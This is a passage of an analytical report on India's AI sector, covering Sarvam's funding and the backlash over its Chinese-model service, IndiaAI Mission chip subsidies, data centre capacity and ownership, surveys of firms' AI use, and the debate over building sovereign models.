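Sarvam raised $234 million in June at a valuation of $1.5 billion. HCLTech paid $150 million of that for roughly a tenth of the company. Dina (2026), in *Sarvam is India's newest AI unicorn after a $234m round*, attributes HCLTech's interest to its clients, which include banks, insurers and governments. Some of them are nervous about sending sensitive data through American clouds, and HCLTech can now offer them an Indian model. The two companies will also develop models together for HCLTech's clients around the world, according to CNA's *Indian AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million* (2026).

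Nvidia later added $75 million, which took the round to about $309 million and the valuation to $1.51 billion. Dhruvaraj puts Sarvam's total funding since 2023 at about $349 million. Tracxn's figure of $345 million for 2026 alone is hard to reconcile with that total, because it would leave only about $4 million for earlier years, and ThePrint had already reported in February that the total was more than $50 million. Tracxn may have counted some money twice or included a later investment. The difference hardly affects Sarvam's lead, because all other Indian-language AI companies together raised $54 million in 2026.

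Das reports that American export controls on Anthropic's models, imposed on 12 June, boosted funding for sovereign AI. The controls can't explain much of HCLTech's investment, which became public three days later and must have taken weeks to negotiate. Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026), a Bloomberg report, dates Sarvam's $1.5 billion valuation to April. Either date is too late for the BIS study to have included the valuation.

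Adding Sarvam now would raise India's count from 22 to 23 if nothing else had changed. Sarvam would account for only 0.3% to 0.7% of the total value, depending on which of the three possible lists of Indian firms is used. For models to make up 5% of the middle of the three totals, $299 billion, India would need about ten companies as valuable as Sarvam.

The gap with American developers is even larger. In February, ThePrint gave OpenAI's valuation as $500 billion and Anthropic's as $380 billion, which are more than 300 times and 250 times Sarvam's later valuation. OpenAI alone was worth more than the combined value of the Indian AI firms on any one of the three lists.

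Sarvam's valuation is nevertheless high for its revenue, which rose thirtyfold in the year to March 2026 but only to Rs 451 million, or about $5 million. Investors valued it at about 300 times its yearly revenue, while HCLTech's shares trade at less than three times revenue. HCLTech may have accepted a higher price than a purely financial investor would, because it also wanted a model to sell to clients. The $1.5 billion valuation is mostly a bet on Sarvam's future, including a model with more than a trillion parameters that it plans to launch by spring 2027.

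The BIS study's method would count HCLTech's $150 million stake in Sarvam twice, towards infrastructure as part of HCLTech's market value and towards models as part of Sarvam's. The stake would also raise the share of deals that Indian AI firms make in India and lower the share they make within their own layer.

### The dispute over Chinese models

In mid-November 2026, Sarvam introduced Token Factory, a service that lets other companies use a range of AI models through one connection. It runs in data centres in India and offers Sarvam's own model alongside models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI. Deccan Chronicle reports that many people online objected because Sarvam had been one of the main advocates of Indian independence in AI.

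The timing of the launch added to the anger, because on 17 November, in the same week, Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reported a warning from Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan against depending on foreign models. But Sarvam had already launched a similar service in July, and by August it was running open-weight models (ones whose parameters anyone can download) on Indian computers. The Chinese names seem to have caused much of the anger.

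Critics accused Sarvam of straying from its original aim of building Indian models. They also objected that it was building a business on foreign technology after receiving cheap access to chips from the government. Pratyush Kumar, the other co-founder, replied that running a service for other developers' models does not conflict with Sarvam's long-term goal of training its own, and promised several new models within two weeks, 葉 reports.

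Kumar's defence is reasonable but incomplete. Customers have good reason to want the Chinese models, since Z.AI's GLM-4.5-Air was among the models that beat Sarvam 105B in April. A company with $5 million in yearly revenue also needs other income if it wants to train a model with a trillion parameters. When a Chinese model runs on Sarvam's computers, its developer doesn't receive the customers' data and can't switch the model off. The developer can stop publishing new versions, though, and Indian customers would still depend on its choices about what the model learned.

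The objection about public money is harder to answer. It would be strongest if Sarvam ran Token Factory on subsidised chips, and much weaker if it paid full price. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, accept that a company with public support must answer for the technology it was supposed to develop. But they blame the government more, because it committed about 83% of its computing subsidies to developers of foundation models and left little for researchers and smaller firms. In their view, India has backed a few champions without creating the conditions for an industry around them.

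They also doubt that companies running AI models for others are secure enough. Criminals now sell prompts and answers stolen from such companies for about $1,000 per terabyte, and India has no mature security standard for these providers. Keeping data in the country would not help much if the Indian provider protected it badly.

Token Factory would probably count towards India's model layer in the BIS study, because the classification prompt also includes companies that run models for customers, whoever developed them. Sarvam could stay in that layer even if it stopped training models and sold only Chinese ones.

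## Chips, data centres and engineers located in India

When Sarvam runs a Chinese model on Nvidia chips in an Indian data centre, the model, the chips and the data centre can all have different owners. The BIS study assigns firms to countries by headquarters, so it can't show how much AI equipment is in India or how many people there work for foreign technology companies.

Business Standard's description of India as "thin" in compute still holds when the equipment located there is counted. The study's compute layer covers the firms that make or sell hardware, so a Mumbai data centre full of Nvidia chips counts as infrastructure. India has a fair amount of data-centre capacity but rather few AI chips, and it makes hardly any. Its main strength in compute is its chip designers, many of whom work for foreign companies.

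### The IndiaAI Mission's chips

The IndiaAI Mission, which has a budget of Rs 104 billion (about $1.1 billion), gets most of its computing power from private companies that bid to supply it. The lowest bid for each type of chip is the reference price. Researchers, start-ups and public bodies apply for computing time through a website, and a committee can cover up to 40% of the cost.

In the first round, ten companies offered 18,693 chips, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). About 69% were Nvidia H100s, the type that Sarvam used, and the rest included Nvidia's newer H200 and two types of AMD chip. The Centre for Society and Policy (2026) at the Indian Institute of Science puts the total at more than 34,000 by May 2025, over three times the original target. The centre describes these chips as "provisioned", which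 may include chips that suppliers had promised but not yet installed.

The suppliers include the Indian companies Jio Platforms, Tata Communications, Yotta and E2E Networks. Business Standard names five chipmakers, all American: Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google.

An hour on an H100 costs about Rs 140 ($1.50) at the lowest bid, and the full subsidy would cut that to Rs 84. International cloud companies charge $3.67 to $4.10 an hour for an A100, the H100's predecessor, according to the centre's figures. An Indian researcher can therefore rent a better chip for less than half the price, even without the subsidy.

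Demand has nevertheless been weak. By November 2025 the mission had allocated 22,754 chips, about two-thirds of the total. In October 2026 a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake" in India, and that suppliers should be able to sell computing time to customers anywhere in the world. In the latest round, for 10,000 more chips, the government plans to buy five years of computing time itself and pass it on to users. At the average price of Rs 115 per chip per hour, paying for every hour of those five years would cost about Rs 50 billion, nearly half of the mission's budget.

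Demand is weak despite concern in India about a shortage of AI computing. One likely reason is that few Indian companies train models, and those that only use them can pay the developer for each answer. Smaller users may also want chips but be unable to afford them, which would fit Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan's complaint about how the government divided its computing subsidies.

The official figures on usage are hard to reconcile. In August 2026 a minister told parliament that the government had approved 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects (ANI, *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*, 2026). The centre's figure for subsidies, nine months earlier, was Rs 4.4 billion. Dividing the subsidies by the hours gives about Rs 470 an hour, more than three times the full hourly price of an H100. The hours total must therefore leave out some big users, probably the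 model developers. A cluster the size of Sarvam's, with 4,096 chips, would use 9.3 million hours in about three months.

### Larger clusters and public supercomputers

The American company xAI had about 200,000 AI chips at its site in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2025, roughly six times as many as the IndiaAI Mission had arranged to get from all its suppliers. Yotta plans to install 95,000 Nvidia chips in Delhi for $7.5 billion, according to *Yotta’s $7.5B GPU Bet Reshapes India’s AI Race* (2026), from the trade site Compute Forecast. That single site would have nearly three times as many chips as the mission's total.

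India also has public supercomputers, mostly for science and weather forecasting. Prokerala's *India's supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026) reports that there were 40 in September, with a combined capacity of 68 petaflops (68 million billion calculations per second), nearly twice the capacity in March 2025. In the June 2025 list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, the United States had 175, China 47 and India fewer than ten. China's count is probably too low, because its laboratories have largely stopped submitting their fastest machines.

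These petaflop figures can't be compared directly with those for AI chips, because supercomputer ratings normally use high-precision arithmetic, while AI models can use much lower precision. A single H100 delivers about one petaflop at that lower precision. The government has ordered an AI system of about 1,100 petaflops for a data centre in Delhi. If that rating is also for low-precision arithmetic, the system would match only about 1,100 H100s.

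### Data centres that run and data centres on paper

The usual figures for data centre capacity come from property consultancies, which measure the power available to the computers in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). Cushman & Wakefield counted 1,789 MW in India's seven largest markets in mid-2026, according to Prokerala's *India's data center capacity surges to 1,789 MW in Jan-June* (2026). Another 509 MW was under construction, and 3,351 MW was planned. Mumbai had 890 MW in operation, half of the total, according to Foo's *Asia Pacific’s Data Centre Development Pipeline Reaches Record 26.5GW in H1 2026* (2026).

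Other consultancies get different numbers. JLL puts running capacity in June at 1.6 GW in Prokerala's *India's data centre capacity expected to jump to 6 GW by 2029* (2026). CBRE expects 2 GW by the end of the year, according to Prokerala's *India's likely to add 200 MW data centre capacity in H2* (2026), which implies about 1.8 GW in June. A report covered in IANS's *India’s data centre capacity likely to surge 40 pc annually* (2026) already had 2.2 GW in 2025. The consultancies don't even agree on what opened in the first half of 2026:

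| Consultancy | Running in mid-2026 | Opened in the first half of 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| JLL | 1.6 GW | 85 MW | 6 GW by 2029 |
| CBRE | about 1.8 GW | 130 MW | 2 GW by the end of 2026 |
| Cushman & Wakefield | 1.8 GW | 178 MW | 3.9 GW more by 2030 |

India would have to build much faster to meet the forecasts for 2029 and 2030. To reach 6 GW by the end of 2029, it would have to add about 1.3 GW a year, more than seven times the pace that JLL measured in early 2026. Projects are getting bigger, which helps. Knight Frank, another consultancy, counted 27 planned sites above 100 MW, up from 15 in 2025, according to Prokerala's *India's data centre pipeline shifts towards larger facilities* (2026). But Malaysia had 1,039 MW under construction and Thailand had 859 MW, compared with India's 509 MW.

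CBRE put data-centre capacity in the main American markets at 10.9 GW in mid-2026 (Vincent, 2026), about six times its implied figure for India. The American figure excludes the rest of the United States.

Editorji's *India ranks second in APAC* (2026) reports that Cushman & Wakefield ranked India second in Asia-Pacific for data centre capacity in May, with 1.6 GW. That is about a twentieth of the 32 GW that JLL estimated for the whole region in September, according to Xinhua's *AI boom drives power demand as Asia-Pacific data center capacity to double* (2026). If both figures are roughly right, the leader, presumably China, must have several times India's capacity.

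India compares much better by number of data centres. The Centre for Society and Policy quotes 274 for India, 381 for China and 4,165 for the United States in November 2025. But these counts are a poor measure of computing power, since Britain has 499 on the same list and China surely has far more of it than Britain.

Most of India's data centre capacity also has little to do with AI. An H100 needs very roughly 1.4 kW, including its share of the server and cooling, so 34,000 of them would need about 50 MW, less than 3% of the capacity running in India. The rest mostly serves websites, bank records, video and business software, though private AI chips must account for some of it. Investors have committed $173 billion to Indian data centres since 2021, and CBRE ties just over 15% of that to demand for AI.

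### Indian and foreign owners

The consultancies' totals combine Indian-owned and foreign-owned capacity. JLL comes closest to separating the two. It forecasts that global cloud companies will build 1.4 GW for themselves by 2029, nearly 30% of the new capacity. Foreign investors will own some of the rest, and Indian owners often rent space to American cloud companies, which bring their own chips.

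Ownership of data centres in India can be mixed, as in Google's project in Visakhapatnam, a port city in the state of Andhra Pradesh. AdaniConneX, a joint venture between India's Adani Group and the American company EdgeConneX, is developing campuses of about 1 GW there in partnership with Google, according to The New Indian Express' *AdaniConneX's Vizag data centres to use air cooling, cut freshwater consumption* (2026). Counting data centres by landlord would give a very different result for this site than counting them by who uses the computers.

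### Chip plants and server assembly

By August 2026 the Indian government had approved 12 semiconductor projects worth Rs 1.64 trillion (about $17 billion), and three had started commercial production. ANI doesn't name the three or their products. Two of the best-known projects are in Gujarat. Micron, an American company, announced in 2023 that it would assemble and test memory chips there. Tata Electronics is building a factory with Taiwan's Powerchip to make chips of 28 nanometres and larger, which go into products such as cars and display panels.

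Tata's factory couldn't produce Nvidia's H100, because TSMC makes that chip with a process several generations newer than Tata's. Some of Micron's memory might end up in AI servers, but memory chips also go into phones and laptops.

Google's next project in Visakhapatnam is more directly about AI. The New Indian Express' *Google takes Vizag AI hub beyond digital infrastructure* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 Google announced a plant there to assemble complete racks of AI computers, with their chips, cooling and networking. This is compute work in the BIS study's sense, but the chips are the expensive part of a rack, and assembling racks takes much less skill than making chips.

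### Engineers who work for foreign companies

India is much stronger in chip design. Its government often says that about a fifth of the world's chip designers work there, many for companies such as Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm. In 2023 AMD opened a design centre in Bengaluru that it called its largest. So Indian engineers may well have worked on some of the AMD chips that the IndiaAI Mission now rents, but all of AMD's value still counts as American.

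Chip design is a small part of what foreign companies do in India. Their offices, known as global capability centres, also handle software, accounting, research and customer service for the parent company. The centres employed 1.9 million people in 2024 and 2.36 million in 2025, according to World Bank figures reported in *AI investment surges in India, but adoption stays low* (Basu, 2026). The 2025 figure is about ten times HCLTech's workforce.

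As Basu points out, this count includes all jobs, not just those in AI. An accountant who processes invoices for a German carmaker counts the same as an engineer who trains models for Google. If one in twenty worked on AI (an invented share), that would be about 118,000 people, and they would add to India's total in the BIS study only if an Indian AI producer owned their centre. The count also grew 24% in a single year, which is so fast that part of the growth may come from a wider definition.

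### One data centre counted two ways

Google's site in Visakhapatnam is part of a $15 billion investment and should open in 2028. The state's chief minister has said it will open on 15 August, India's Independence Day (Aruna, 2026, *Google Data Centre To Be Inaugurated On August 15, 2028*). Google doesn't disclose how much power the site will use, but AdaniConneX's figure of about 1 GW indicates its size.

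The 1,000 MW site would raise India's running capacity by 56%, from 1,789 MW to about 2,800 MW, but it would not change India's total in the BIS study. If investors valued the site at its $15 billion cost, that amount would be part of the market value of Google's parent company, and the study would count all of it as American. Adani's share might raise the value of an Indian company, but the study would probably not class Adani Enterprises, the group's main listed firm, as an AI producer because it also runs airports and mines.

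Conversely, if HCLTech built its planned AI data centres in Texas, they would add to India's AI value even though the capacity would be in America.

### What India gains from Google's site

A data centre is a much worse way to create jobs than an engineering centre. An average Google data centre employs about 4,200 construction workers a year for three to five years, and then "hundreds" of specialists, the company's regional head of infrastructure says in Gulf News' *Why Google’s massive $15b AI data centre in India has sparked protests* (2026). He adds that each job inside supports nine outside. Company estimates of this kind tend to be high, since some of the people outside would have had work anyway. Another AI data centre near Visakhapatnam, which the state approved in August, will employ at most 1,000 people and cost Rs 314 billion, or about $3.3 million per job, according to Business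 Standard's *Andhra approves ₹31,387-crore green AI data centre project in Visakhapatnam* (2026).

In February 2026 the government proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that serve customers worldwide from Indian data centres (Ministry of Finance's *Exemption from Minimum Alternate Tax (MAT) to All Non-Residents* (2026)). They would have to serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller, whose business stays taxable. If a related company runs the data centre, it can declare a profit of 15% on its costs, which the tax office will generally accept without a detailed audit (Takshashila's *Union Budget Proposes Tax Holiday for Global Cloud Services* (2026)).

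Suppose the related company spends $500 million a year to run a site. It declares a profit of $75 million and, at a tax rate of about 25%, pays $19 million in tax. The foreign parent might use the same computers to earn $1 billion from customers abroad and owe India no tax on that income. Most of the profit would therefore go to the parent's shareholders.

Data centres in India respond faster to users there and let companies keep sensitive data in the country. Business Standard reports that Indian customers of Amazon's cloud can already use Anthropic's and OpenAI's models without their requests leaving Mumbai and Hyderabad. But the tax holiday rewards companies for serving customers abroad, which means much of a site's capacity may never be available to Indians.

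Indian courts and regulators have power over a data centre in Visakhapatnam that they lack over one in Virginia. But an American company that owns a data centre in India must also obey American law. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad, and the American government can restrict which models those companies offer.

Local activists want Andhra Pradesh to stop approving data centres until there is more evidence of their effects. Their worry about water is reasonable, since a 100 MW site with water-intensive cooling can use about 2 million litres a day, according to the Centre for Society and Policy. At that rate, a 1 GW site would use 20 million. Google chose air cooling, which usually takes more electricity, after its own assessment found pressure on the local water supply. It says it will pay for the grid upgrades its site needs.

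### Dependence or capacity

Nara Lokesh, Andhra Pradesh's technology minister, argues that the project will make the state a global AI hub, with local manufacturing and well-paid jobs. The Centre for Society and Policy argues more carefully that access to computing lets Indian developers grow, and that stronger domestic capacity then makes their access more secure. It recommends a mixture that includes foreign clouds, but Amazon Web Services, a foreign cloud provider, supported the centre's project.

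*AI Markets and Competition in India*, by Malik, Jain and colleagues, warns that large cloud companies' partnerships with Indian start-ups and IT firms throughout the AI supply chain create new dependencies. A start-up that also relies on its cloud provider's models finds it even harder to switch providers. The paper's proposed remedies include wider access to computing and rules that make different companies' systems work together. Its information ends in September 2024, before most of the recent investment, and its funding came from Prosus, a Dutch internet company with interests of its own.

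The IndiaAI Mission struggles to find users for its chips even at less than half the international price, which weakens the case for adding capacity. Another gigawatt of Google's computers is therefore unlikely to produce many more Indian models, though the site should make cloud services faster and bring some work to Visakhapatnam. The dependence that Malik and colleagues describe comes mainly from software and contracts, so an Indian start-up can be just as tied to a cloud whose computers are in Singapore as to one whose computers are in India.

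## Surveys of AI use and the argument over what India should build

Weak demand for the IndiaAI Mission's chips is less surprising given how few Indian firms pay for AI. In October 2026 the World Bank reported that 3.5% of Indian firms paid for AI software or subscriptions, compared with 23.1% in the United States. The relative gap in use was smaller, with rates of 23.4% in India and 42.7% in the United States, according to Basu.

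### The World Bank's survey

The Indian figures almost certainly come from a telephone survey that the World Bank (2026) documented in August. In March and April, the market research company NielsenIQ interviewed 1,355 establishments (single workplaces, such as shops or factories) that had already taken part in a general business survey with 10,479 interviews. The new questions covered their use of AI, its effect on jobs, obstacles to using it and what they expected from it.

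The World Bank weighted the answers to represent registered establishments with at least five employees, mainly in manufacturing, construction, trade, transport, hospitality, information and communication, and professional services. The survey leaves out farms, banks, insurers, hospitals, schools and government offices, as well as India's many small unregistered businesses. Including unregistered businesses would probably lower the share that use AI.

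A simple random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points for use and 1 point for payment. The weighting makes the true margins wider, but both gaps with the United States are more than 19 points. Comparability is a greater worry, because the documentation covers only India and doesn't show whether the American survey used the same questions or sampled similar firms.

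If every firm that pays for AI also counts as a user, about 15% of Indian firms that use AI pay for it, compared with 54% of American ones. Free tools are probably good enough for many Indian firms. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity had also given many Indians at least a year of free access to paid plans.

India scored 0.27 on the World Bank's AI Adoption Index, and the United States scored 0.85. The index covers purchases of AI software, the use of advanced applications and the use of AI in a firm's core work. Because it includes purchases, it partly repeats the finding about payment.

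### Why other surveys find more AI use

Other surveys find far more AI use among Indian businesses. In a study of micro, small and medium-sized firms by the Confederation of Indian Industry and the Indian School of Business, 65.8% of firms used AI tools, according to Business Standard's *Two-thirds of MSMEs use AI tools, but only 21% deploy biz software* (2026). The International Monetary Fund says nearly 60% of Indian companies use some form of AI, according to ETV Bharat (2026).

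The definition of "use" probably explains much of the difference. A shopkeeper who tried ChatGPT once might answer yes to one survey and no to another. In the study of smaller firms, three times as many firms used AI tools as used customised software or systems for managing stock, orders and accounts. Most of the AI users therefore probably have a chatbot that helps write messages rather than a system connected to the rest of the business.

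American results vary too. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, reports a survey in which roughly 70% of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia had adopted AI. Comparing that figure with India's 23.4%, or India's 65.8% with America's 42.7%, would be meaningless.

One survey that does compare countries, Deloitte's *Indian enterprises lead global peers in at-scale AI adoption across most functions* (2026), finds that 40% of Indian respondents reported significant or full use of AI, against about 28% worldwide. Deloitte, a consultancy that sells AI services, surveyed enterprises, while the World Bank included workplaces with as few as five employees. Both results could be right if large Indian companies use AI heavily and ordinary ones hardly use it.

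### Could weak demand hold back Indian models?

None of these surveys tests whether a lack of paying customers has held back Indian model developers. It is reasonable to infer that it has, though, because developers have to recover the fixed cost of training a model from their customers.

Suppose India and the United States each had a million firms, and every firm that paid for AI spent $1,000 a year. (Both numbers are invented.) At the World Bank's rates of paid AI use, Indian firms would spend $35 million a year and American firms $231 million. A developer that needed $100 million a year could earn it from American firms alone, but not from Indian firms, even if every paying firm were its customer. An Indian developer would have to sell abroad, where buyers can choose the best American and Chinese models, or depend on investors and the government.

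There are good reasons to doubt that low demand in India is the main obstacle. The share of firms that pay for AI is a poor measure of total spending, because a few large customters can spend more than thousands of shops. Sarvam's customers include an insurer and India's national identity system, and the World Bank's survey covers neither insurers nor government bodies. Low demand might also result from weak products, if firms would pay for AI that worked well in their own language. And HCLTech became a large company while earning only 3% of its revenue in India.

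### What Indian AI developers use

In August 2026 The Dialogue, an Indian think tank, published a study of competition in Indian AI that drew on AI start-ups and developers, businesses that use AI, and consumers. Free Press Journal's *85% Of AI Developers Rely On Public Cloud* reports that 85% of the developers used public cloud services, meaning computers rented from a provider that also serves other customers, and 96.2% used open-source tools.

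The article does not give the number of developers surveyed, but the percentages fit a sample of 106 almost perfectly. For example, the reported 96.2%, 74.5% and 47.2% match 102, 79 and 50 developers out of 106. Many larger samples would fit too. With 106 developers, the margin of error on the 85% would be about 7 points, even if The Dialogue chose them at random.

The two main figures are a weaker measure of dependence on foreign companies than they seem. A developer who rents chips from Yotta uses a public cloud, as does one who rents from Amazon. "Open-source tools" can include the free programming libraries that AI developers use almost everywhere, so the 96.2% figure doesn't show that nearly all of them build on open models. A more useful result is that over 79% consider open-source models at least a partial substitute for proprietary ones.

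In the survey, 74.5% of the developers said they had enough choice of computing providers. This is some evidence against Malik and colleagues' worry that start-ups become tied to one cloud company. But developers can have plenty of choice when they start and still find it expensive to switch later, and the survey couldn't include anyone who gave up because computing cost too much.

The developers had more complaints about data and staff, problems that more chips would not solve. Only 15% found government datasets readily accessible, and 47.2% called the supply of skilled people a major barrier.

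### Spreading existing applications

Vincent Belinga, a senior economist at the World Bank, thinks India should first get more out of AI that already exists. He told the news agency ANI, in an interview carried by Webindia123 as *World Bank says India should scale small AI applications* (2026), that countries can adopt existing applications, adapt open-source AI to local conditions, or develop frontier models (the most advanced ones) from scratch. Belinga wants millions more Indian firms and workers to use AI, and wants India to invest in frontier models only where it has a comparative advantage. In Telecomlive's *India can win in AI deployment despite lagging in advanced chips* (2026), Neelkanth Mishra, then newly appointed an executive director of the World Bank, likewise pointed to healthcare, education and banking.

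The case for this approach is that most of the benefit of AI goes to people who use it, whoever made the model. The World Bank estimates that AI could add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points to India's annual labour productivity growth over the next decade. After ten years, output per worker would be about 1% to 8% higher than otherwise. In an economy of roughly $4 trillion, even 1% is $40 billion a year. The range is wide because the result depends on how fast AI spreads and on other investments.

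Some evidence comes from farming in Telangana, where AI weather forecasts led some small farmers to spend up to a third more on their farms, while others saved up to $560 each, according to Prokerala's *Agriculture to health, India reaps AI gains* (2026). Those are the largest effects, so the average farmer gained less. An advice service in Odisha grew from about three million farmers in 2022 to more than seven million, but these figures do not measure how much their harvests improved.

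Critics can reply that an economy running on imported AI keeps paying foreign companies and has little say over what they sell. The World Bank partly agrees. Its *World Development Report 2026* (2026) argues that importing tools is not enough, but also that developing countries don't need to build trillion-dollar general models.

The line between applications and models is also less clear than in Belinga's stages. One Indian success the World Bank highlights is AI4Bharat, a research laboratory at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras that trains its own translation and speech models. Indian languages may be the kind of comparative advantage Belinga has in mind, in which case his advice would support some of what Sarvam does.

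### Small models for particular jobs

India's finance ministry reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, the AI chapter of the ministry's yearly review of the economy, the Economic Survey 2025-26, recommends small models made for particular uses. It argues that India is short of money, computing power, electricity and water, and that trying to build frontier models would cost too much for a business model that may not last. Small models can run on phones and ordinary computers, so hospitals and government offices could keep sensitive data on their own machines, and many more companies could afford to take part.

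The chapter supports this with a ten-year simulation of Indian data-centre operators, each of which needs finance, chips and a grid connection to expand. In the basic version, demand grows by 24% a year, and chips soon account for most of the operators' waiting time. In another version, the ministry assumed that investors require a return of 10% instead of 15% and that Indian demand grows faster. Operators then got finance sooner but still had to wait for chips.

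The Economic Survey 2025-26 presents this simulation as a stress test, not a forecast. The result follows partly from the assumptions that demand always grows and the supply of chips is uncertain. The IndiaAI Mission, by contrast, has had chips on offer but too few users. The simulation is therefore weak evidence that a chip shortage will limit India, although the argument about cost doesn't depend on it.

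A harder problem for the ministry's plan is that a small model need not be Indian. Google's free Gemma 4 31B beat Sarvam 30B in every language of the L3Cube test. An Indian start-up that wants a small model for farmers or nurses might do best to adapt Google's. That could serve those users very well, but it would not create an Indian model industry.

Developers also often train small models on answers from larger ones. The chapter concedes in a footnote that frontier projects will produce know-how that helps the smaller ones. India could still get much of this from published research and open models, but it would then depend on developers in other countries continuing to publish.

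### Losing access to American models

Supporters of sovereign AI worry most that a foreign government or company could cut off access. The Economic Survey raises a related concern that relying on foreign companies for AI could limit India's diplomatic choices, much as countries already use control of chips and critical minerals to pressure others.

The danger became more concrete in June 2026. Das dates American export controls on Anthropic's models to 12 June. Six days later, Business Today's *India’s AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (2026) described the United States as extending its controls from chips to frontier models. The article's tags name Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but its summary does not specify which customers lost access or for how long.

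Those details matter because a licence rule for a few sensitive uses would hardly affect an Indian insurer, while a ban on all foreign customers, even for a week, would show that a company can lose the model it has built its work around with almost no warning. Without the details, the episode is good evidence that Washington is willing to restrict models, but not that Indian businesses suffered.

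An Indian model could serve as insurance against losing access to American ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of this happening were 2% each year and that the loss would cost India $20 billion. A perfect substitute would be worth up to $400 million a year, even if Indians rarely used it in normal times. A model that could do only half the work would be worth about half as much.

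Sarvam's models are a weak substitute because they are well behind the best American models. India can also insure itself more cheaply by downloading open-weight models from several countries, including the Chinese ones that Sarvam offers. The World Bank similarly warns developing countries against deeper dependence on any single supplier.

Critics of sovereign AI also point out that Sarvam trained its models on American chips, so Washington could still slow India down. They are partly right, because export controls could stop new chips from arriving. But the chips already in India would keep working, while India could lose access in a day to a model that runs on an American company's computers. Indian-trained models would therefore reduce the damage from a sudden cut-off more than from a long one.

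### Chosen companies or a whole industry

Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan object less to building models than to how the government supports them. They draw on ThePrint's analysis of 304 approvals for subsidised computing up to 8 October 2026:

| Recipients | Committed subsidy | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation-model developers (16 approvals) | Rs 10.58 billion | 83% |
| Government departments and state-owned companies | about Rs 1.6 billion | 12.5% |
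| Researchers, students and fellows | Rs 0.1 billion | 0.8% |
| Everyone else | about Rs 0.5 billion | about 4% |

Some researchers received a subsidy of only Rs 18, or about 19 US cents. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan argue that an industry grows out of a very large number of experiments, many of which fail, and that the government relies too heavily on committees to choose who gets scarce computing power. They say India lacks, for example, start-ups that check whether AI providers handle customers' data safely.

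An uneven split can be fair, since a developer may need thousands of chips at once and a student may need one for a month. At the full subsidy of Rs 56 an hour for an H100, the researchers' small share would still pay for about 2,500 months of work on a single chip. That may be too little, depending on how many researchers applied and how many the committee turned down or discouraged, but the approvals don't show those numbers.

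The government could also argue that spreading the money thinly would produce no competitive model. But that defence only works if the chosen developers succeed, and concentrating the money means a bad choice wastes more of it.

In *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle*, written for the think tank Carnegie India, Suri (2025) welcomed the IndiaAI Mission's broad plan but found that in practice it had concentrated on chips and, to some extent, Indian-language models, while neglecting talent, data and research. In 2019 nearly all of India's top AI researchers went on to work abroad, but by 2022 almost 20% stayed in India. Suri wants India to fund four to six research centres with internationally competitive salaries and to make far more Indian data available. The Dialogue's later survey supports him on data and talent, though it mostly reflects the needs of developers rather than those of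 the firms that might use their products.

Suri thinks better research and data would help Indian companies build both applications and models, so India doesn't have to choose between them. He also thinks the government's "AI for All" policy needs a plan for competitiveness alongside it. But his proposals would take years to work, and they wouldn't protect anyone who lost access to an American model in the meantime.

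### What the BIS study adds to the argument

A supporter of sovereign AI can use the BIS study's finding that India has negligible value in AI models to argue that the government should fill the gap. Belinga could treat the same finding as a sign that profit-seeking investors don't expect Indian models to make money.

The study can't settle this argument because it measures where value was in 2025, not what another dollar of investment would earn. Suppose a country's IT services firms are worth $200 billion and its model developers $1 billion. Investing another $100 million in the developers might add $500 million to their value, or nothing if their next model fails, and the starting totals would be the same in both cases.

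Firms' valuations also leave out much of what the two sides care about. If better forecasts save a farmer $560, India's AI total rises only if an Indian AI producer earns something from the forecasts. A backup model that India never needs may have little market value, even if it is worth having.

Rishabh and Shreeti's regressions don't identify the best policy either, because they show only correlations. Repeating the study every few years would be more useful, because it would show whether Indian firms were gaining value in models or applications. To judge the subsidies, the government would also need to compare the developers it supported with similar ones it turned down.
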